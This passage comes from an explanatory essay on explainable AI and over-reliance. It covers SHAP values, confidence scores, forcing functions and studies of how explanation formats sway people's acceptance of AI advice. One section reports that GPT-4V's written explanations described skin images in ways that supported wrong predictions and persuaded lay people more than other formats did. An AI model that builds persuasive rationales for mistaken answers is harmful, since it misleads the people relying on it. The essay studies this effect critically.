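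The confidence scores were hard to improve on because they showed people where the AI was likely to be wrong. The AI got eight of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone who followed the AI on the other 25 would get 24 right. If they judged the uncertain 25 themselves, with the 82% accuracy that people had on their own, they would get about 20.5 of those right, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. People who saw the confidence scores also achieved 89%, although they may not have used this method.

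People can over-trust confidence scores too. The neural network that judged the reviews gave badly calibrated scores at first, and the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone. Their results therefore don't support showing a model's raw confidence scores.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not reflect this change in behaviour. When the AI is right 84% of the time, the two effects can easily cancel out. For example, if an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right and lowers it by five when it is wrong, overall accuracy rises by only 0.04 points (0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5).

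On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation seemed to help when the AI was wrong, improving accuracy by 5%. Most people could see those mistakes themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned from the obvious mistakes to rely less on the AI. If so, an explanation is most dangerous when readers can't spot the error alone, which is also when they most need advice.

In a pilot study, the harm was less pronounced when the explanation also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their decisions didn't measurably improve. Doubting the advice evidently wasn't enough, because they still had to find the right answer.

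People also liked some explanations that didn't measurably help them. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's assistance useful when it came with highlights made by a person, which showed both sides for uncertain answers. When it came with only a confidence score, 57% found it useful. For the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar lack of benefit. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right in 49.8% of cases after seeing its answer, and in 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They would presumably have done much better by always following the AI, so their main problem was relying on it too little, and the explanations did not fix this.

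In the same experiment, people who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to adopt conflicting advice. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%. Participants' confidence also rose during each case, while the explanations left accuracy unchanged. But the reported test covers all the stages together, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the rise. The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

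In an earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people with AI advice were slightly more confident than people without it, and adding an explanation made no further measurable difference. Dermatologists may react differently. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that they trusted an AI system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its decisions in text and marked regions of the image.

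Some evidence suggests that past cases work better than feature attributions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which non-experts saw either the features that mattered to a model or similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. On the tabular data, people who saw the important features did, if anything, slightly worse than the control group. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes the control group as having had no AI advice at all. If so, part of the examples' benefit may have come from the advice itself.

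### A SHAP plot and a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested SHAP on 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of ordering blood products before operations. For each written case, they decided what to order, saw a system's advice, and decided again. The advice came as a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, or a result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. There were six cases for each format, and the researchers balanced the order of the formats.

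They measured acceptance with the *weight of advice*, which shows how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who used it in one of their apartment experiments, define it as:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> is the person's first answer, *m* is the advice, and *u*<sub>2</sub> is the final answer. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the system recommends 6, and she then orders 5. She has moved 3 of a possible 4 units, so her weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

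The measure is undefined when the first answer already matches the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. This version also ignores direction, so if the surgeon responded to the recommendation of 6 units by ordering none, she would score 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards it.

The table shows the average weight of advice for each format. The top row is an estimate from the averages for the three ranks of clinician.

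| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability of the system (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Clinicians moved furthest towards the advice when they saw the clinical explanation. They also trusted the system more, were more satisfied with the explanation and found the system easier to use. The satisfaction ratings are less informative than the others because clinicians who saw only the result had no explanation to rate.

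The researchers conclude that clinicians are more likely to accept advice when it comes with a clinical explanation than when it comes with SHAP. But the clinicians who saw the clinical explanation also saw the SHAP plot, so the experiment compares SHAP alone with SHAP plus text. It can't show whether the text would have worked as well alone, whether it worked by making the plot understandable, or whether any additional material would have had some effect.

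The faculty changed the most. They were the most sceptical of the bare result, but with the clinical explanation they accepted the advice as readily as the residents did. Experienced doctors may therefore be more likely to want a reason, but not hard to convince once they get one. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were probably only about 11 faculty members. Format also seems to have mattered less in surgical departments, where the averages were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

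### When acceptance improves a decision

Weight of advice rises in the same way whether the advice is excellent or dangerous, so a higher weight isn't necessarily better. With the average weights in the table, the surgeon who plans to order 2 units and receives a recommendation of 6 would order 4.0 units after the bare result, 4.4 after the SHAP plot and 4.9 after the clinical explanation. If the patient needs 6 units, each format brings the order closer to the right amount. If the patient needs 3, the error grows from 1.0 unit to 1.4 and then 1.9.

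The ideal weight depends on how accurate the clinician and the system are. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

σ<sub>c</sub> is the clinician's typical error and σ<sub>s</sub> is the system's. If both are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.50, the weight clinicians gave the result alone. A weight of 0.73 would be ideal if the system's typical error were about 60% of the clinician's. So whether the clinical explanation improved or worsened these clinicians' reliance depends on the system's accuracy, which acceptance scores don't measure.

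A doctor could give the advice the right weight on average but still trust it in the wrong cases, which is the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues describe. To detect this, a researcher needs to calculate the weight of advice separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

The apartment experiment shows that acceptance doesn't always rise with understanding. People who saw the simple model's weights relied on its predictions about as much as other people relied on the eight-feature model when they saw only its output. A clinical explanation may persuade doctors in a way that a list of weights doesn't persuade lay people, perhaps because it relates the advice to reasons doctors already use.

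In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of healthcare professionals who treat heart disease, many participants liked SHAP because its explanations matched their clinical experience. One said the top feature was the one they would have guessed. Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but most found the display intuitive after a brief explanation. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* also concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without an additional verbal explanation.

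If an explanation matches a clinician's experience, that is some reason to think the model has learned something sensible, but the model can rank the usual risk factor first and still be wrong about the individual patient.

### Heat maps, similar cases and text

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several formats and recorded what people did with both right and wrong advice. In their first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each participant saw its advice in one of four formats:

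- the prediction and a confidence score
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had contributed to the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model from 2023 that can process images

People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each format.

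| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column of the table, and those that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so both changes mean that people agreed with the AI more often. They agreed most often when it gave its reasons in words.

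Wrong advice may have caused larger losses because people initially disagreed with it more often, not because they found it more convincing than right advice. If they started with 70% accuracy on both kinds of image, they would have disagreed with 30% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. With written explanations, they would then have switched to the right advice in 45% of those disagreements (13.4 of 30 points) and to the wrong advice in 30% (21.1 of 70 points). On that assumption, people had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but far from enough.

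Written explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would lead to higher accuracy than the plain prediction even with a mediocre AI, as long as it was right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and dismissing a melanoma because of a persuasive paragraph does much more harm than making an unnecessary appointment.

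The differences between formats are less certain than the effect of having AI advice at all. Overall accuracy didn't differ measurably between formats. The main evidence against written explanations is that accuracy was lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right, and this drop was an estimated 4.8 percentage points larger with written explanations than with the plain prediction (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3, p = 0.035). This result needs replication because each person saw only two wrong predictions and the researchers made many comparisons.

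In the study by Xu and colleagues, similar images also increased agreement with wrong advice, whereas the experiments by Chen and colleagues favoured examples. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues showed only images that shared the AI's diagnosis, so people saw no evidence against it. Including similar moles with the other diagnosis might have made them less certain.

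In the second experiment, 153 primary-care doctors had the harder task of typing in a diagnosis for each image, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the doctors' first choice was right in 11.5% of cases, and its advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. The plain prediction helped most and the written explanation least, although the difference between the two, about eight points, could easily be due to chance.

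Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. *Nature Medicine* published the study, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading sharply with clinical training.

The doctors' low starting accuracy is a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. They started at 11.5%, compared with about 70% for the lay people, so their accuracy had much less room to fall. If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy on that case stays at zero. To find out whether the doctors resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, not how often they ended up wrong.

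Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" people among them than among the doctors (p = 0.037). Both groups did the same task, but the measure of deference still depended on accuracy, because people counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A student who rejected every wrong suggestion but couldn't name the disease would also count as deferential. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the doctors' greater knowledge.

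*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded what doctors looked at when an AI gave safe or unsafe recommendations. They paid more attention to the unsafe recommendations than to the safe ones, but no more to any of the four types of explanation that came with them. The doctors may therefore have recognized from the recommendation itself that something was wrong, without using the explanation to investigate. There was no measurable link between how useful they said the explanations were and how much they looked at them.

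### SHAP values rewritten as stories

Language models make it easy to turn SHAP values into sentences. A bank could give a model the applicant's data, the SHAP values and the baseline, and ask it to explain the prediction to a loan officer. Instead of "missed payments: −0.8, age: +0.5", the officer might read, "The applicant's missed payments counted strongly against her, although her age partly made up for them."

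The sentence is easier to read, and readers are unlikely to make the common mistake of taking it for the model's predicted probability. But it omits the units and the reference group, and the officer can no longer see that one effect was 1.6 times as large as the other. If the baseline is a strange one, the officer is even less likely to notice than with the chart. A more careful version could at least name the reference group, as in "Compared with the average applicant, her missed payments lowered the score."

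A language model can also add a reason that the SHAP values don't contain. If it writes that the missed payments "suggest she is struggling to manage her debts", it is explaining the applicant's life rather than the prediction. Some participants in the 2020 survey invented similar stories themselves, such as the one about widowed people inheriting money. When a language model writes the story, the officer has no easy way to see which parts came from SHAP.

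A program could check whether the text names the right features and gives them the right signs and order. It couldn't use the SHAP values to check a claim about debts, because they contain no information about it. Even text that passes every check can accompany a wrong prediction. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the text is accurate, whether people prefer it and whether they make good decisions with it. In the study of blood orders, clinicians liked the SHAP plot better with a clinical explanation, which is some evidence about preference but not about whether they would have caught bad advice.

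The skin experiment comes closest to testing reliance on such text, but GPT-4V was giving reasons for another model's prediction rather than describing feature attributions. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V tended to describe the image in ways that supported it. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This was plausible to a lay person because few moles are perfectly symmetrical. Text restricted to describing SHAP values would leave less room for finding supporting evidence, so it might mislead people less.

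The written explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, text had a more noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among the low-rated explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that non-experts found the text more convincing when it was vague or generic.

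This seems to conflict with the evidence that people take precise numbers as a sign of confidence. But a vague sentence may also convince people, because they can easily match it to whatever they see. "Irregular border" fits many moles and is harder to check than "the border deviates from a circle by 14%", which someone could measure. If this is right, a language model that turns precise SHAP values into general phrases could reduce false precision and still make the explanation more persuasive.

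Xu and colleagues think that fluent text gives people an illusion of understanding, because it connects the visible features to the conclusion and leaves readers less to work out. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the texts also differed from the heat maps in content and tone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound more confident. Newer language models might produce explanations that express uncertainty more often, or that make a more persuasive case for a wrong answer.

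People who saw only a prediction and a confidence score also followed much of the wrong advice, and lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. Text was therefore not persuasive only because it replaced numbers. For lay people, fluent text seems to have added to a reliance that was already excessive. Someone who over-trusts SHAP values could over-trust a written version partly because it sounds sensible.

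### How far the results agree

Several experiments provide evidence that explaining a recommendation can make people follow it more often even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this on two of their three tasks, with highlighted words in one and written arguments in the other. Xu and colleagues found signs of it among lay people. Showing people the model's weights also kept them closer to a bad price in three of the four apartment experiments. But the effect seems to have reversed on the book reviews, and feature attributions didn't measurably weaken people's resistance to bad advice in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues.

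Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to a calibrated confidence score brought no measurable gain on any of the tasks they chose. This is fairly good evidence that explanations add little for those tasks, but it is weaker evidence for professionals, who may learn something from an explanation that a crowdworker can't. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to an AI's predictions and explanations, described the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood.

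There is much less evidence comparing particular formats. In one study of 63 clinicians, adding a clinical explanation to a SHAP plot increased acceptance, and one experiment suggests that text misleads lay people more than a prediction alone does. Neither isolates the effect of turning numbers into words. A direct test would give people the same SHAP values as numerals, bars or sentences, with the same mix of right and wrong advice, and record their answers before and after they see it. This would show whether sentences help people tell right advice from wrong better than numbers do, or only persuade them to switch to the AI's answer more often.

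## What reduces over-trust in numerical explanations

The best evidence on how to reduce over-trust comes from experiments in which participants swapped ingredients or solved mazes, so applying it to SHAP requires some care.

### Interrupting quick acceptance

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design step that interrupts a quick judgement so that people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Forcing functions are a natural remedy for satisficing, which means settling for the first plausible answer, because people who are made to keep looking may find a better one.

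In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested forcing functions on 199 crowdworkers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave two numbers for each: the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. The researchers intended these explanations to be comparable to SHAP's. For a quarter of the meals, the AI suggested replacing an ingredient fairly low in carbohydrates instead of the highest one.

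In the ordinary versions of the system, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Other versions had one of three forcing functions:

- *On demand*: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- *Update*: participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could revise their choice.
- *Wait*: participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove.

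| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. A bank might still accept this trade-off if following wrong advice costs it more than rejecting right advice.

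The results were weaker for the complete decision, which also included choosing the replacement. People followed the AI's wrong suggestion in 30% of cases with the ordinary versions and in 26% with forcing functions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't measurably differ, so it isn't clear whether the click, the first answer or the delay works best.

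Participants rated the system as more complex when it had a forcing function (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse. A company that chose its interface by user preference could therefore easily choose the one that misleads users most.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mainly help people who already enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who scored high on this trait and from 50% to 37% among low scorers. Only the fall among high scorers was statistically significant, but the two falls were similar in size. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers rose by 21 percentage points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. The gap was wider for the complete decision, where the increases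 were nine points and three, so the worry is reasonable but not well established.

A SHAP package could use the *update* design by asking data scientists to sketch how they expect age to affect income before it shows them the chart. Anyone who had drawn a smooth curve would have more reason to question a spike at 38. A delay alone might help less, because novices in the study by Naqvi and colleagues were careful but still trusting.

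### Making mistakes cheaper to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as the task itself, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when checking the answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task alone.

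One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. These participants could therefore check an answer by following the route instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no measurable difference in small or medium ones. The estimated effect of 1.74 is probably in log-odds, in which case someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but didn't find one, so one can't tell from their theory exactly how hard a task has to be for the explanation to reduce over-reliance.

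Further studies changed the cost of checking and the reward for it:

- When the route appeared as a list of words ("left, left, up, right"), people over-relied more than when they saw it highlighted, and about as much as people who got no explanation.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and the study was exploratory.
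- When each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people over-relied less.

The last result suggests that some over-reliance in unpaid or flat-rate experiments is due to low stakes. Low stakes may also explain some of the mistakes in the 2024 satisficing experiment.

SHAP values can't easily expose errors the way the highlighted route does. A line through a wall proves that the AI is wrong, but SHAP values add up correctly whether the prediction is right or wrong. A simpler chart would make the values easier to read but wouldn't help people find wrong predictions. To apply the idea to loans, the bank would have to add something that can expose an error, such as a link from "missed payments" to the payment record, or a button that reruns the model with a different value.

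The blue route also depended on software that could detect the mistake. A bank's software generally can't detect mistaken predictions, but it can detect some warning signs, such as an implausible number of high earners who are exactly 38.

### Labels, ranges and warnings

Stating a SHAP value's units and baseline should help people who mistake the value for the model's prediction. It requires little more than space on the screen. The evidence is indirect but encouraging. When Kaufman and colleagues redesigned a chart of a biased model to make its information explicit, readers understood the model better and trusted it less.

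Reporting a range for each value, based on several runs with different random samples, is meant to prevent false precision. If five runs give −0.78, −0.83, −0.80, −0.76 and −0.83 for missed payments, "about −0.8" is a fair summary, but "−0.8042" is too precise. Five runs take roughly five times as much computing as one. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which two runs of SHAP on the same model and data give different sets of important features.

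A range that shows the sampling error in a SHAP value doesn't include the effect of choosing another reference group, which can reverse the value's sign, or the chance that the prediction is wrong. A reader who sees "+0.5, range 0.4 to 0.6" may therefore become more confident in the value or the prediction than the range justifies. The label has to state what the range covers.

Warnings work best when they point to a specific problem. In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's weights no longer did measurable harm once a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. This result gives little support for a general notice that "SHAP values do not show causation", which would look the same on every chart and could soon be ignored.

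A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the model produced one result and not another. A common kind is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The software finds this change by altering the input until the decision changes. Someone refused a loan might be told, "With an income $200 higher, the model would have approved your loan." Martens and colleagues consider this more useful to the applicant than a SHAP chart of 100 features, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once with the higher income.

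But a decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, so the bank can choose a convenient one. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant to earn more, stay ten more years in her job and borrow $100,000 less. It doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. Both explanations are true of the model, so an auditor should be able to test other changes, not just confirm the one the bank gave.

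Replacing the model with a glassbox model, such as a GAM, removes the gap between the model and its explanation. It also avoids adding a second complex system to deal with the first, which Martens and colleagues find ironic in post-hoc methods. But the false peak at 38 and the bad apartment price both misled people who could read the model directly, so people need to question a glassbox model and its data just as much.

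### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, the person considers the possible answers, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without having to recommend any. This should reduce anchoring on the AI's answer, but it takes more effort, and Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better when an organization has to make decisions at scale.

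Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on lay people who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. They measured the evidence from each feature as its *weight of evidence*:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here *h* is a possible answer, such as "high price", and *x* is a feature of the house. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the others. Excellent construction then has a weight of log(0.60 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.10 in favour of "high price". A negative weight would count against that answer. A reader could check this number by counting houses, which isn't possible with a SHAP value.

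One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It relied less on wrong recommendations than the first group did, but was also slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right.

The system didn't remove the AI's influence, because the price with the most evidence in its favour would usually be the one the AI would have recommended. Participants who saw all the evidence also relied on it more than on their own knowledge of houses. That reliance helps when the evidence is good, but it could be dangerous if a fault in the data has distorted every bar.

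*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a test with SHAP values. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. In the evaluative version, one button showed the features whose SHAP values favoured a high income, and another showed those that counted against it. Other groups had no AI, only a recommendation, only the evidence, or both the recommendation and the evidence.

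Participants could earn up to £6 on top of their £3 fee, depending on their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth. An estimate of 70% for a person with an above-median income scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 and gets no bonus. The evaluative version didn't significantly improve these scores, and people used the evidence only superficially.

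The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Le and colleagues used six features and showed evidence by default, while Kornowicz used 20 and showed it only on request. In a pretest, people struggled to understand the evidence when it was shown as bar charts, so Kornowicz added text. With only two possible answers, sorting SHAP values into "for" and "against" adds no information, because evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one. His study also focused on overall performance, so it doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

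### Training people to question numbers

After the three-robot experiment, Ehsan and colleagues suggested combining numbers with sentences and prompts, so that AI students notice how little they can learn from the numbers. They also suggested training students on simulations in which some of the numbers are faulty. For people without an AI background, they suggested examples in which indecipherable numbers are meaningless. Their last suggestion was to state on the display what the numbers can and can't do.

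That paper didn't test any of these proposals. Adding sentences to numbers can also make people more likely to accept a recommendation, as the clinical explanation did in the study of blood orders. Whether the sentences make people more critical probably depends on whether they describe the limits of the numbers or give reasons to accept the recommendation.

Students who see faulty numbers in training but don't learn to recognize them can only trust all numbers less, including the good ones. Ehsan and colleagues point out that nobody can tell correct Q-values from faulty ones without examining how the robot learned. The training would also need to teach students how to check the numbers. For SHAP, students could compute values for a model trained on scrambled data, see that they still add up perfectly, and then find the fault by testing the model on new cases.

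The maze experiments also give reason to doubt that seeing an AI's mistakes is enough to prevent over-trust. All participants first practised with an AI that made some errors, and they learned after each maze whether their answer was right. Many still accepted the AI's wrong answers later. The practice may have helped somewhat, but the experiments had no group without it for comparison.

### Harm that nobody intended

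In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) define these pitfalls as harmful effects of AI explanations that nobody intended or anticipated. They distinguish them from *dark patterns*, which are designs that deliberately trick people. If a bank displays SHAP values to help its officers, and the officers approve bad loans because the numbers look scientific, that is a pitfall. It becomes a dark pattern if the bank notices this effect and adds decimal places to discourage applicants from complaining.

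The distinction matters because a search for bad intentions won't find a pitfall. Ehsan and Riedl add that a pitfall may become visible only after people have used the explanations, and that good intentions don't excuse designers from looking for it. They propose work at three levels:

- *Research*: study how people with different backgrounds interpret the same explanation.
- *Design*: encourage reflection instead of acceptance, for example with what-if questions. They favour *seamful design*, which deliberately reveals some of a system's complexities and limits while hiding details that distract.
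- *Organization*: train designers and users to recognize pitfalls, and let staff resist incentives to increase adoption at any cost.

These are proposals, and the main example given for them is weaker than presented. The three-robot experiment is cited as a case of numbers increasing trust, but neither group had more confidence in the numerical robot than in the others. The concept is still useful for a bank, because it is a reason to study its officers' decisions even if everyone who designed the display meant well.

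### Choosing an explanation for its purpose

Martens and colleagues argue that no explanation is good for everyone, because an explanation's quality depends on who needs it and why. They list five purposes, which the table applies to the bank.

| Purpose | Person | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Winning acceptance for the system | Manager | Accuracy on past loans, and the main patterns in the model |
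| Justifying a decision | Refused applicant | A change that would have led to approval |
| Catching a mistake in one case | Loan officer | The values for this case, with links to the records |
| Improving the model | Data scientist | SHAP values or GAM curves for many applicants |
| Learning about the business | Credit analyst | Patterns to test with other methods |

The goals of winning acceptance and catching mistakes can conflict. If the bank designs an explanation to win acceptance, it succeeds when people follow the model, but catching mistakes sometimes requires people to reject the model's output.

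In the paper's imagined cases, explanations do harm both when people rely on them and when people can't understand them. In one, a judge throws out a plea agreement because the explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record, although the model has predicted a *low* risk of reoffending. In another, a credit officer can't understand 20 SHAP values and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. The paper doesn't establish how often such things happen and calls for research to find out. It also notes that an explanation may not be worth having. A card company that spent one cent explaining each of 100 million legitimate transactions a day would spend $1 million daily on something its customers don't want.

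Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. High-risk systems include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

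Article 14 doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other explanation. It aims to make people aware of automation bias, but awareness may not change their behaviour. A loan officer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation because checking it would take too long.

### The loan explanation, rewritten

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing a 50-year-old applicant, and the officer's screen shows "missed payments: −0.8042, age: +0.5013, income: +0.1987". She can't check any of this. With made-up figures, a better version could begin with three statements:

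- The model predicts a 75% chance of repayment. The bank's minimum is 80%.
- The values below are in log-odds of repayment. They start from 1.5 (about 82%), the average for last year's applicants, and add up to 1.1 (75%).
- The values don't show whether the prediction is right. Of 400 people with similar scores who got loans under the bank's earlier rules, 302 repaid.

The values would follow in a table:

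| Feature | Applicant | Average | SHAP value | Range between samples | Prediction with the average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.9 to −0.7 | 87% |
| Age | 50 | 40 | +0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 65% |
| Monthly income | $3,200 | $2,800 | +0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 71% |
| 17 other features | – | – | −0.3 | – | – |

The officer can add up the values herself: 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.1. This confirms only that nothing is missing. The last column is more informative because it shows the result of rerunning the model with a changed input. In this simple model, each missed payment lowers the log-odds by 0.4, so with two missed payments instead of three, the prediction would be 82% and the model would recommend approval.

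The recommendation therefore depends on one payment, so the officer knows what to check. The number 3 should link to the payment record. If the applicant paid on time but another bank recorded the payment as late, the recommendation is wrong, and a chart of SHAP values could not have shown that error.

The table should have a note under it explaining that age would get −0.25 in a comparison with approved applicants, whose average age is 55, to remind readers that the values depend on the reference group. The applicant needs a different explanation because she can't undo a missed payment. Her letter should name a change she could make, such as borrowing less, if rerunning the model shows that the change would be enough for approval.

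The bank could also ask the officer for her own decision before it shows her the model's. If all this added three minutes to each of 40 applications a day, she would lose two hours. The bank could save most of that time by showing the full version only when her first answer differs from the model's or the prediction is close to 80%, but then she would be less likely to catch cases where she and the model made the same mistake.
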